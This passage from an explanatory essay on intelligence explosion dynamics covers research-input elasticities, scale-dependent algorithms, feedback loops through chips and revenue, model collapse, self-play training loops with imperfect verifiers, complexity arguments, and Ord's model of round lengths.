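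Each version has a serious weakness. If the first were right, adjusting for the size of the companies' models should not have changed the estimate, but the adjustment cut it from 2.58 to about zero. The second rests on poor data. Nobody had figures for how much computing power each company used for research, so Whitfill and Wu took a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. The exact ratio wouldn't matter if it had been constant, but using a constant ratio amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, and that number is one of the two inputs whose relationship they wanted to measure. They acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

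The first result, 2.58, is also less stable than it looks. It stays above 1 when they leave out 2024, use only DeepMind, or start in 2020, but it drops to 0.89 when they calculate the price of computing power differently. They describe the results of these checks as qualitatively similar, even though 0.89 falls below the threshold of 1. The difference might matter less in practice than the threshold suggests. With equal weights, a σ of 0.89 would let research effort grow roughly 300-fold before the limit, which is plenty of room for an explosion.

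The choice between the two versions depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If results from a model a thousandth of the full size carry over reliably, the same chips can run a thousand times as many useful tests. A fixed advantage of this kind doesn't change the conditions in the table. But if AI researchers kept getting better at using small experiments to predict the results of large ones, their labour would substitute for computing power, and computing power would limit progress less and less.

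Some forecasts assume that computing power limits the loop. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model how slower growth in computing power would affect the length of tasks that AI can complete. In their model, algorithmic progress depends on investment in computing power, and they point out that this assumption rules out a software-only singularity. The model is therefore useful for exploring what would happen if computing power were a bottleneck, but it can't be evidence that the bottleneck exists.

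### Algorithms that need scale

Some inventions pay off much more in large models than in small ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes experiments on the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. In a training run of about 10^15 operations, an LSTM needed 6 times as much computing power to match the Transformer. At 10^17 operations, it needed 28 times as much. The researchers extrapolate to 91 times as much at the scale the Transformer's inventors used when they introduced it in 2017. A laboratory limited to the smallest of these runs would have seen that the Transformer was a good idea, but would have had little reason to think it was one of the most important in the field.

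Other improvements hardly depend on scale, or matter little at any scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* credits the Transformer with a gain of 10 to 50 times in large models, and multi-query attention, a later change to one part of it, with no gain in training. It also describes how far a company can get with limited chips. Export controls kept the Chinese company DeepSeek from freely buying the best ones, but it trained its V3 model in 2.788 million chip-hours, equivalent to about 2,000 chips running for two months. DeepSeek is an imperfect test of a closed loop, though, since it could also learn from what better-equipped laboratories had published.

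Most estimates of the returns ratio r come from years when training runs were growing fast, which biases them. Tom Davidson, one of the researchers behind the estimates discussed earlier, illustrates this bias with an invented example in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026). A company trains one model with 10^25 operations and, a year later, another with three times as many. Matching the second model with the old algorithms would take 10^26 operations, so the new algorithms seem to be 3.3 times as efficient. But part of that gain exists only because the second model was bigger. If the company used the new algorithms with the old amount of computing power, it might find that they were only 2.5 times as efficient. In a software intelligence explosion the amount of computing power stays fixed, so the smaller figure is the right one to use.

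Davidson expects the bias to be small. He guesses that companies compare their algorithms every few months, and training runs grow much less than threefold in that time. That is plausible, but even a small bias can matter when r is this close to 1. Because r is a ratio of growth rates, replacing 3.3 with 2.5 would lower it by about a quarter, taking Davidson and Houlden's central estimate from 1.2 to about 0.9. The correction in this example is made up, and the real one may be far smaller. To settle the question, the companies would have to publish the comparison, as Davidson asks them to.

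Small experiments can also make a design look worse than it is. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on each combination of yearly model designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better designs made training 3.7 times as efficient, and better data 12 times. Their largest runs used 10^19 operations, about a millionth of the 10^25 in Davidson's example, so these tests would have underrated a design that needs scale.

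Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, also attributed much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms. According to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he disclosed in December 2026 that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. He added that progress might speed up as AI takes over more algorithm research, even if training runs don't grow much. Kaplan also thinks algorithms have dominated recent gains, but he considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

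The two statements are consistent if most of the chips go into finding the algorithms and serving customers, and few into the final training run. Anthropic's total supply of computing power has grown. In the third quarter of 2026 it spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure, a rate of close to $40 billion a year, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. In all of 2023 it spent $433 million. The company's modest training runs are therefore good evidence that a single run need not be enormous, but poor evidence about how fast a laboratory could find new algorithms with a fixed stock of chips, which Anthropic has not had.

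### Loops that produce their own inputs

So far the stock of chips has been an outside input, but that changes if better AI leads to more or better chips. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill distinguish three feedback loops by what the AI improves.

| Feedback loop | What AI improves | What it needs from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, data and training methods | A stock of chips |
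| Chip technology | The design and quality of chips | Factories that can make the new designs |
| Chip production | The number of chips, through factories, robots and power stations | Raw materials, land and energy |

The first loop alone drives a software intelligence explosion. Adding the second gives what they call an AI-technology explosion, and all three together give a full-stack explosion. Each wider loop lets AI increase something that limited the narrower one. The wider loops also take longer to complete, because a new factory takes longer to put into use than a new algorithm, which can be running the same week.

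Loops that would each slow down alone can accelerate together. Suppose AI does all the research on both software and chips, and r is 0.7 for software and 0.5 for chips. If research labour doubles, software can go through 0.7 extra doublings before its growth falls back to the old rate, and chips can go through 0.5. Better software and better chips both let the laboratory run more AI researchers, so labour rises by 1.2 doublings, or a factor of 2.3. This is more than the initial doubling, so growth accelerates, as it does whenever the two values of r add up to more than 1. The figure of about 5 for chips in the previous section would easily meet this condition, though it probably overstates what extra researchers alone could achieve.

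Economies contain many more connections than this. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) gives a general condition for progress to accelerate in a network of technologies that help one another. As Cunningham and colleagues explain it, the method starts with a table that has a row and a column for each thing that can accumulate, such as algorithms, training chips, research chips and data. Each entry is the percentage by which the yearly gain in one rises when the stock of another rises by 1%. The table's dominant eigenvalue measures how strongly the network reinforces its own growth, and progress accelerates if this number is above 1. For the two rival laboratories discussed earlier, it is 1.2.

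Money provides some of the connections, since better AI earns more revenue, revenue pays for more chips, and more chips lead to better AI. Cunningham and colleagues divide the total for an AI company into three parts: the core loop, in which better AI finds better algorithms; revenue that pays for training data and computing power for training; and revenue that pays for computing power for research. Under their simplifying assumptions, progress accelerates if the three parts add up to more than 1.

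Suppose, using invented numbers, that the core loop has a strength of 0.7, so it would slow down by itself. If a 1% rise in capability raises revenue by 0.3%, and 1% more training chips raises capability by 0.5%, the second part has a strength of 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.15. If the third part has a strength of 0.2, the total is 1.05 and progress accelerates. The second part doesn't require better algorithms, since in principle a company could accelerate progress just by selling its AI and buying more chips with the proceeds.

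This affects whether the loop needs an independent driving force. Chips that an AI company buys with its revenue are part of the loop, because their number grows as AI improves, even if people design, make and install them. A company with human suppliers and customers could therefore have a stronger loop than the sealed building of AI researchers, which can't buy anything. Relying on people for an input doesn't make it scarce if they supply more of it as AI improves.

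They may not do so for long. Cunningham and colleagues warn that shortages of electricity or capital, or slow growth in the rest of the economy, could hold back the supply of chips. If Anthropic's spending kept growing fourfold a year, it would reach about $10 trillion a year after four more years, roughly a third of current US GDP. That growth would have to slow unless AI had made the economy much larger by then. The loop through money is also limited by how much customers are willing to pay.

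In a simulation by Davidson and colleagues, calibrated to trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors lead to a singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't overturn this result if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. The result therefore depends on the same race between automation and difficulty as the 95% example, and Charles Jones expects the last weak links to take a long time to automate. The simulation shows that modest automation in the rest of the economy can make a large difference, but it can't be used to predict how soon AI will be able to do the remaining tasks.

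### Friction

Real laboratories are messier than any of these equations. In *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) identifies three assumptions behind the usual picture of recursive self-improvement: the loop is closed, each model brings a bigger improvement than the last, and the loop keeps running without losing efficiency. He expects AI to become central to developing AI, but he thinks friction will break all three assumptions.

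Lambert's first example of friction is that AI agents are good at research with one clear target. Autoresearch, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, lets agents work directly on chips to lower a model's error on a test. But people don't always find a model with a lower error more useful. Lambert argues that the best human researchers instead make many ideas work together. He estimates that in the later stages of training, more than 90% of the challenge is getting the last 1 to 3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at other things.

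This is a good weak-link argument. An agent that quickly does the first 97% of the job has not removed most of the difficulty. The argument matters less if agents learn to balance several targets at once, and Lambert gives no strong reason to think they can't. He compares research with writing, where he thinks models stall because people disagree about what is good, but he accepts that research has a much higher ceiling.

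Other frictions he describes are already part of the standard model. He observes that the more agents and computing power a laboratory devotes to a problem, the more loss and repetition appear, which a λ below 1 represents. He also cites the "complexity brake" proposed by Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen, the idea that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder, which corresponds to β. The evidence he quotes is that the number of patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900. Technology kept advancing for more than a century afterward, so the brake evidently didn't stop it.

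A loop can also accelerate despite losses. Suppose that without friction, every gain in one round leads to a gain 1.5 times as large in the next. If friction wastes 20% of each gain, the next is still 1.2 times as large. After ten rounds the gains are about 6 times their original size instead of 58 times, so friction has slowed progress a great deal, but progress is still building on itself. If friction wastes 40%, each gain is only 0.9 times as large as the last, and the process dies away. Lambert's third assumption is therefore stronger than an explosion needs. He would have to show that the losses are large enough to push the loop below its threshold.

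Friction that gets worse with every round is a bigger threat, and Lambert thinks that building leading models is becoming more complex. If the multiplier starts at 1.5 and falls by 10% each round, gains grow for four rounds and then begin to shrink. Progress would speed up and then slow down, with or without people. Lambert forecasts a trend that looks "more linear than exponential" in hindsight, which would still have no upper limit.

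## Learning without new human data

The reconstructed argument holds that AI must stop depending on people before its progress can explode. Some sceptics hold that an AI that learns only from its own output gets worse. If both were right, an intelligence explosion would be impossible, because the independence it requires would make the AI worse. There is good evidence for the second claim, but the harm comes from the AI learning only from its own output, not from learning without people.

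### How models forget rare things

A language model learns by imitating text. If it imitates text that an earlier model wrote, it loses rare things first. Suppose a fact appears in one of every 1,000 sentences, and a model reproduces that proportion perfectly. If the model writes 1,000 sentences for its successor, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains the fact. The successor then can't learn the fact or pass it on. If the fact survives, it faces a similar risk in the next round.

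*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) calls this loss model collapse. It shows that in this simple case the process always ends with a model that produces the same output every time, though this takes a long time with large samples. With N sentences, the chance that two random ones differ shrinks by about one part in N per round, so it halves after about 700 rounds with 1,000 sentences and about 700,000 rounds with a million. Real models also make learning errors, which compound across generations and can do damage much sooner.

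One test of this used OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. Each generation of the model produced continuations of passages from a standard text collection, and the next generation trained on them. Perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, rose from 20 to 28. The models got worse but still learned part of the task. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, the damage was minor. The text-generation method favoured the most likely continuations, which probably made rare ones disappear faster.

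### Keeping the original data

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on simple children's stories and had each model write stories for the next to train on. Prediction error rose from round to round when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the researchers added the new stories to the old ones.

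They explain the difference with a simpler model that fits straight-line relationships. If new data replace the old, every round adds the same amount of error. If all the data accumulate, round i adds only 1/i² as much as the first, so the total error stays below a fixed limit. In a third case, each round replaces the data with a larger, purely synthetic set, and round i adds 1/i as much as the first. The table gives the total error as a multiple of the first round's.

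| Rounds | Replace the data | Replace with a growing synthetic set | Keep everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.64 |

A fixed stock of old data can therefore prevent collapse without anyone writing anything new, even as its share of the training set shrinks towards zero. In the story experiment, even the original stories came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, though those models had learned from human text.

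Keeping the data sometimes only slows the decline, as in an experiment with pictures of faces where details such as glasses still disappeared. Even when bounding the error prevents collapse, it only keeps later models about as good as the first. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* reports a more hopeful result, that generations of simplified neural networks that learn from each other's output can settle on a structured dataset instead of degrading. It isn't clear whether this carries over to real language models, which are much more complex.

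### Zenil's model

Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*, turned model collapse into an argument against the singularity. In his model, each generation trains on the mixture

αP + (1 − α)Q,

where P is real data, Q is the current model's output and α is the share of fresh real data. If α stays constant and every generation learns the mixture perfectly, the models converge on P. If α is zero, their output becomes less and less varied. Zenil thinks a self-improving AI would start with human data and become more autonomous, so that α falls towards zero. The average of its output then wanders away from the truth:

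new error = (1 − α) × old error + a random error.

The outside data pull the error back towards zero, and the pull weakens as α falls. If the random error added each round has a typical size of 1, the total error settles at a typical size of 2.3 when α is 10%, and 7.1 when α is 1%. When α is zero, the total keeps growing, reaching about 10 after 100 rounds and 100 after 10,000. Even a small amount of outside data therefore greatly limits the error, as it did in the test that kept 10% of the original text.

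This conclusion depends heavily on several assumptions. The first is that each generation throws away all earlier data. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues kept the earlier data, errors stayed bounded even without new real data. The second is that each generation imitates everything its predecessor produced, good or bad. The third is that success means matching P, so if P were human chess games, a program that played far better than people would count as having drifted from the truth.

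In a revised version of the paper, Zenil accepts that a shrinking share of real data is not decisive by itself. He now sees the danger as "epistemic closure", in which an AI's proposals, training targets and tests all come increasingly from the AI itself. He also reports an experiment in which learning systems tried to infer the short program that generated a sequence of bits. One system trained on its own predictions and scored 54% on outside tests, barely above chance. A second, which also received randomly chosen observations that an independent verifier had checked, reached 99%. A third chose which observations to have checked and reached 100% in fewer rounds. All three agreed perfectly with the evidence they had accepted, so internal agreement could not show which one was learning. This is a toy problem, but it separates outside evidence from human help, because the useful evidence came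 from a verifier.

### Rules, tests and votes

Self-play is the oldest way to learn without human examples. A chess program plays against itself, and training makes it more likely to choose the moves that led to wins. The rules determine who won, regardless of what the program predicted. The opponent improves along with the program, so the games stay hard enough for it to keep learning. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned this way, and Zenil exempts it from his argument because the rules of a game provide a perfect test of who won. He doubts that any such test exists for open-ended work with language.

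Absolute Zero, a method from 2025, extends self-play to programming. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes how one model both sets the tasks and solves them. Each task is to find a program's output, the input that produced a given output, or a program that fits some examples. A computer environment checks that each task is valid and supplies the right answer, so the model can't decide what a program outputs, even though it can write a bad question. *What Improves, Who Drives It* credits the method with making the model better at both setting and solving tasks.

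R-Zero, also from 2025, has no such referee. One copy of a model sets questions and another answers each one many times. Training treats the most common answer as correct. If seven of ten attempts at a sum give 12 and three give 15, training rewards 12, even if the right answer is 15.

Voting strengthens whatever the model already tends to answer, so it helps when the model is usually right. On a yes-or-no question that the model answers correctly 60% of the time, a majority of 11 attempts is right 75% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the majority's accuracy falls to 25%. R-Zero also gives the question-setter the highest reward when half the answers agree, because such questions are neither too easy nor too hard, but the vote is often least reliable on those questions.

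### The gap between producing and checking

Checking an answer is often easier than finding one. You might have to try two dozen primes to find the factors of 8,633 by hand, but you can check that they are 89 and 97 with one multiplication. Researchers call this difference the generation–verification gap. It lets a model learn from its own attempts by producing many, keeping those that pass the check and training on them.

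The check can be imperfect, but its errors affect what later models learn. Suppose a model answers correctly 30% of the time, makes ordinary mistakes 65% of the time and makes persuasive mistakes 5% of the time. A checker passes 90% of the correct answers, 20% of the ordinary mistakes and all the persuasive ones. Each new model learns to give the answers that passed, in the same proportions.

| Round | Correct | Ordinary mistakes | Persuasive mistakes |
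|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 65% | 5% |
| 1 | 60% | 29% | 11% |
| 2 | 76% | 8% | 16% |
| 3 | 80% | 2% | 18% |
| 4 | 79% | 0.4% | 20% |
| 8 | 72% | 0% | 28% |
| 15 | 55% | 0% | 45% |

Accuracy rises quickly while the checker weeds out ordinary mistakes, then falls as persuasive mistakes replace correct answers. If the checker passed only half of the persuasive mistakes, accuracy would climb towards 100%. In this example, the loop keeps improving if the checker passes correct answers more often than any one kind of mistake. This requirement is weaker than the perfect verifier Zenil asks for, but it is still demanding, because training will find and multiply whichever mistake the checker passes most often.

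To improve its own work, a model must be able to fix mistakes as well as find them. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), models that revise their own text usually stop improving within a few rounds and often fail to correct an error even when told exactly where it is.

### Longer runs in 2026

In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero for 15 rounds on a model with four billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. Its accuracy on mathematics problems peaked in round 4 and later declined, much as in the invented example. They also trained a small separate model on each round's questions and answers and tested how well it predicted the next round's. By round 3 the new material was no harder to predict than the old, so the loop had run out of novelty one round before accuracy peaked. They use this measure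 to focus training on novel material and to stop before the decline. However, the measure can't distinguish novel material from nonsense, which is also hard to predict.

Nonsensical questions were part of the trouble. *Questioning the Questions* (2026) sampled 200 questions from each of five rounds of R-Zero and had a much stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol, judge whether they made sense. The share judged valid fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. R-Zero's filter made the problem worse by keeping questions on which the solver's answers partly disagreed. A badly posed question can easily cause such disagreement, so it can look like a hard one.

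Training on repaired questions gave an average score of 49.9 on seven mathematics tests, compared with 46.5 for the original questions. Bad questions therefore caused some of the decline. But a laboratory with the world's best model couldn't use a stronger one to judge its questions, so it would need another way to judge them.

Access to outside information doesn't guarantee lasting progress either. *Dr. Zero* (2026) describes models that wrote their own questions and learned to answer them by searching for information. They improved substantially but peaked within about 50 training steps, and further rounds added little or nothing.

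In *MM-Zero* (2026), a model that interprets images improved from 50.7% to 54.1% on visual mathematics after three rounds without outside data. Its average accuracy was still rising when the run ended in round five, at 56.6%. That is encouraging, but R-Zero peaked in round 4 of a 15-round run, so five rounds are too few to tell whether this loop has a ceiling.

All these experiments used small models, and none shows what a leading laboratory could achieve. They are better evidence about why progress stalls. Models trained in loops without human examples improve at first, often by several points, but can then get worse if they grade their own work.

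### Four sources of feedback

*What Improves, Who Drives It* sorts the feedback that guides improvement into four kinds.

| Source | Example | Can it run without people? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Raters choose the better of two answers | No | Collecting judgements is expensive |
| The environment | A program passes or fails its tests | Yes, once someone has built it | It misses whatever the tests leave out |
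| Other AI | A model grades an essay | Yes | Judges have biases, such as favouring an answer because of its position |
| Evolving feedback | The grading criteria change as the AI improves | Yes | Scores can rise without real improvement |

Three of the four can run without people, but they aren't equally independent of the system being trained. A program's output doesn't depend on what the model expected. An AI judge may share the model's blind spots, and adding a second judge may not help much, since different kinds of AI judge made related errors in experiments the survey cites. Evolving feedback can replace tests an AI has outgrown, but it can also lower the standard the AI is held to. Some systems therefore keep fixed reference answers and replace a judge only if the new one agrees with them better. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that choosing the best training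 data requires a reliable signal of this sort, which autonomous systems often lack.

A system can therefore be independent of people without being independent of the world. A robot chemist that measures its own results needs no human judgement, but those results can still show that it is wrong. R-Zero also needs no human judgement, but it has nothing outside the model to reveal its errors. The evidence of degradation applies to systems isolated in the way R-Zero is, and gives little reason to think the robot chemist would get worse.

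Some methods reduce the need for human data without eliminating it. *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (2026) describes R-Few, which adds a small set of human-labelled examples to R-Zero, and SPICE, which writes its questions from passages in a collection of documents. A loop like SPICE could be autonomous in the sense used here, because nobody has to supply new data while it runs, but it would still depend on what people had already written.

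AI research falls between chess and essay writing in how easily a computer can judge the results, because it can measure a model's error on unseen data much more easily than the model's usefulness or safety. An automated laboratory could therefore get a reliable signal for part of its work without people. That signal would keep the loop from reinforcing its own errors, but whether progress accelerated would still depend on the returns ratio r and the other conditions in the growth models.

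### Can a program create information?

An older argument would rule out even a loop with a perfect judge. The algorithmic complexity of a program is the length of the shortest program that can produce it. Yampolskiy, in *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, cites the claim that no program can output one more complex than itself, because the first program is already a recipe for the second. He also cites a proof by Mahoney that the complexity of the nth version in a chain of self-improving programs grows at most with the logarithm of n. To recreate version n, you need only the first version and the number of rounds to run. Writing down one million takes 20 bits, so a million rounds of self-improvement add at most about 20 bits of complexity.

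The mathematics is sound, but a system can become more capable without becoming much more complex. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) refers to "a more capable and so a more complex system", and the inference from capability to complexity is the weak step. The rules of chess fit on a page, and they determine the best move in every position. A program that knows only the rules would need an impractical amount of time to work those moves out, while a trained program finds very good ones in a second. Yet the trained program is hardly more complex, since anyone could recreate it from the rules, the training method and the random numbers used in training. Computation gives the program access to consequences that the starting information already implied.

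Zenil's first version made a similar argument using the data-processing inequality, a theorem which implies that a model trained only on its predecessor's output can't contain more information about the real data than the predecessor did. His revision keeps the theorem but adds that it doesn't show which methods can find useful structure in the information already there.

Yampolskiy also offers a proof by contradiction. Suppose a program defined as unable to solve some problem rewrites itself and then solves it. The rewriting was part of the solution, so the program could solve the problem all along. But this only shows that "able" can mean "able now" or "able eventually". In the second sense, a child who will one day learn calculus is already able to do it. The proof doesn't limit how quickly eventual abilities become present ones, which is what matters for an intelligence explosion.

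He also raises the more practical difficulty that a system would have to test for intelligence above its own level, which nobody knows how to do in general. Some abilities are easy to test. A new chess program, for example, can play the old one. The objection still stands for other abilities, such as judging which research problems matter.

A system can learn only so much from computation alone. Researchers have solved checkers, and a program that plays it perfectly can't improve by playing itself. Even a perfect reasoner would need an experiment to find out whether a new drug damages the liver.

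Better thinking can still help an AI learn more from each experiment, as it did for the system that chose its own observations in Zenil's test. Suppose exactly one of a million possible explanations is right. Testing them one at a time would take 500,000 experiments on average, but a researcher clever enough to design experiments that each rule out half the remaining explanations would need only about 20. A still cleverer researcher would also need about 20, because an experiment with a yes-or-no result can't provide more than one bit of information. Once an AI reaches that limit, it has to run more experiments or find ones whose results provide more information.

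## How long each round of improvement takes

Experiments take time, and so does building their results into a new model. The growth equations in earlier sections mostly ignore these delays and assume that every tiny gain immediately speeds up the search for the next one. A real laboratory works in rounds. It finds a better method, trains a new model, and tests it, and only then can it use the better model for research.

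Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, from August 2026, argues that this difference changes what an explosion can look like. He calls the time for one pass around the loop its generation time, a term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. Sometimes the smooth equation is close enough. If a microphone stands 30 metres from its loudspeaker, the howl builds up in steps of about a tenth of a second, and ignoring them does little harm. But a round of AI development can last months or years.

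### Doublings that keep getting shorter

Ord illustrates the point with an example he credits to the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff. It follows the schedule that Chalmers quoted from Yudkowsky for AI researchers that run on the chips they improve. The first doubling of speed takes two years, each later one takes half as long as the last, and speed becomes infinite in year 4. Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because a factory needs that long to make the new chips.

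| Speed | Year reached with no minimum | Year reached with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 16 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 32 | 3.875 | 4 |
| 256 | 3.98 | 4.75 |
| 4,096 | 3.999 | 5.75 |

The two schedules are identical until year 3.75. After that, the researchers with the minimum double their speed four times a year, so it grows 16-fold every year. This exponential growth is extremely fast, but its rate stays constant.

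Solomonoff's own model had no such steps. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, noted that the cost of computing was halving about every four years. Once machines had doubled the effective number of computer scientists, he reasoned, it should halve every two. He wrote this as

dc/dt = Rx and d(ln x)/dt = Ac,

where c is the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together, x is the computing power a dollar buys, and R is yearly spending on artificial researchers. The constant A, about 0.17, gives a halving every four years when c is 1. If R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys as much research capacity as all the human computer scientists have. He calculated that c would then reach infinity after 4.6 years. With a tenth of the spending it would take 11.1 years, and with a hundredth 21.5.

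So cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long. The budget is an outside input that never grows, and the human scientists count towards c throughout, yet the model still explodes. Solomonoff didn't take the infinity literally, because infinities in science usually mean the equations have broken down. He also noted that computing had kept getting cheaper only because radically new technologies kept arriving. But he still thought hundredfold growth in 11 years was very likely.

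The roboticist Hans Moravec considered what happens if people keep working alongside the machines. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, supposed that computer speed V grows exponentially with the world's knowledge W. People alone add knowledge at a steady rate, dW/dt = 1, which gives an ordinary Moore's law. Computers alone add it at the rate dW/dt = V, which is Yudkowsky's equation for engineers who run on their own chips. Together they give

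dW/dt = 1 + V.

Suppose that people alone would double computer speed every two years, and that computers now contribute as much as people do. If both continue, computer speed in the equation reaches infinity in two years. If the people stop, it takes 2.9 years. The computers don't need to be independent of people in this model, and losing human help delays them, because human effort adds to machine effort. To show how people could slow the machines down, we need a model in which improvement happens in rounds and any step that only people can do adds its full length to each round.

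### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

Moravec suspected that his assumption about speed was too generous, so he weakened it. He found that the singularity disappears if speed grows in proportion to knowledge, but remains if speed grows with the square of knowledge. He wondered what happens between these two cases.

We can't answer that question with the usual growth equation, which makes dA/dt proportional to a power of A. Any power above 1, even 1.001, makes A reach infinity in finite time. Ord shows that this is specific to power functions. If dA/dt = f(A), a small gain dA takes time dA/f(A). A singularity occurs if and only if these times add up to a finite total as A goes to infinity.

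The total is infinite for dA/dt = A log A, for example. Moravec (2003) tried a similar equation, dA/dt = A(1 + log A), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*. The table compares Moravec's equation with two similar ones. In all three, A starts at 1 and initially grows at 100% a year, compounded continuously.

| Year | dA/dt = A | dA/dt = A(1 + log A) | dA/dt = A² |
|---|---|---|---|
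| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.5 | 4.3 | 10 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 5.6 | infinite |
| 2 | 7.4 | 595 | – |
| 3 | 20 | 194 million | – |

The middle column shows an intelligence explosion by any reasonable standard, but its values are finite on every date. Squaring the factor in brackets restores the singularity.

This kind of growth could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each one contributes in proportion to the logarithm of that number, because researchers learn a little from one another. Ord finds this plausible but admits that the zone is narrow, since duplicated work or harder ideas could easily push growth out of it. A more ordinary example is a measure that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the monthly growth rate kept rising by 10 percentage points, the measure would be about 310 times higher after a year, but it would not be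 heading toward a singularity.

Improving in rounds makes the zone much wider. Suppose that an AI starts at level 1 and improves once a year by the square of its current level. It reaches 2 after one year, then 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. The smooth version, in the last column, is infinite after one year. Yearly rounds can't produce infinity in any finite period, however the gains grow, because only finitely many rounds fit into the period and each adds a finite amount. So if rounds can't become arbitrarily short, an explosion would ordinarily be faster than exponential but have no singularity.

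### Generation time and doubling time

People usually describe the speed of AI progress by its doubling time, which combines the length of a round with the size of its gain. A loop that doubles capability every three months has the same doubling time as one that quadruples it every six. Suppose that rounds always take three months but multiply capability by 2, then 4, then 16, then 256. The doubling time falls from three months to about 11 days within a year and keeps approaching zero, but there is no singularity because each round still takes three months.

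Ord's theorem states exactly what a singularity needs. Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the lengths of the rounds, and let ΔA₁, ΔA₂, ΔA₃ and so on be their gains. Capability reaches infinity at a definite date if and only if

- the lengths T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite time, and
- the gains ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … add up to infinity.

If the lengths of the rounds add up to an infinite time, only finitely many rounds finish before any given date, so capability is still finite on that date. If the gains have a finite total, capability stays below a ceiling even after infinitely many rounds. If the total time is finite and the total gain is infinite, infinitely many rounds finish by some date and raise capability past every finite level.

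Exceeding one condition by a wide margin can't make up for failing the other. Ord gives two extreme examples, which are easier to compare if A starts at 1 and the first round takes a year in both. In one, round n takes 1/n of a year and multiplies A by 2 to the power A. After four rounds, which take just over two years, A has 620 digits. But the total length of the rounds grows without limit, so A never reaches infinity. In the other, round n takes 1/n^1.01 of a year and adds only 1/n to A. After 100 years, A has reached about 500, and it then goes to infinity within seven months.

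Anyone living through these two processes would care far more about the one without the singularity, so the theorem is a poor guide to which loops are dangerous. It is useful for showing what a literal singularity would require, which looks impossible. By year 100, a round of the slow loop would have to finish in far less time than light takes to cross an atom.

The length of a round also has the advantage of being measured in calendar time, so it doesn't depend on the scale chosen for intelligence. Whether growth in intelligence counts as faster than exponential can depend on that scale, since the logarithm of a quantity that grows faster than exponentially may grow only exponentially.

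### What removing people does

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that rounds can become arbitrarily short. Designing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips takes decades, and designing a better way to train a model takes months. An AI can redesign its scaffold, the software around the model, in seconds, but he expects that loop to run out of improvements quickly if the model stays the same.

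A minimum round length rules out a singularity but still allows an intelligence explosion. Once rounds reach that minimum, growth depends on how much each one improves capability. If each round adds the same amount, capability grows linearly. If each multiplies capability by the same factor, growth is exponential. If the factor keeps rising, the growth rate keeps rising too. For example, four rounds a year that multiply capability by 2, 3, 4 and 5 raise it 120-fold, and if the pattern continues, the next four raise it 3,024-fold.

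Ord finds the case of a constant factor quite plausible, and he infers that growth would go through four phases. At first people do all the research, and capability grows exponentially at human speed. As AI takes over more of the work, the rounds get shorter and the growth rate rises. Once AI does all the work and the rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, at machine speed. Finally, capability approaches one of the ceilings described earlier and levels off.

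In this sequence, improvement accelerates while AI is replacing people and stops accelerating at about the point where AI becomes fully independent. This is nearly the reverse of the argument that an explosion can begin only once AI no longer needs people.

Removing people still matters because it shortens the rounds. Suppose each round doubles capability, and the first takes 12 months, with eight months of machine work and four of human work. The machine work halves with every round until it reaches one month.

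| Human work in each round | Final length of a round | Final growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Four months | 5 months | 5 times |
| One week | about 1.25 months | about 780 times |
| None | 1 month | 4,096 times |

All three laboratories speed up and then settle into exponential growth. Acceleration still happens with people involved, but four months of human work per round limits it severely. A week limits it much less, so how long people take matters more than whether they take part.

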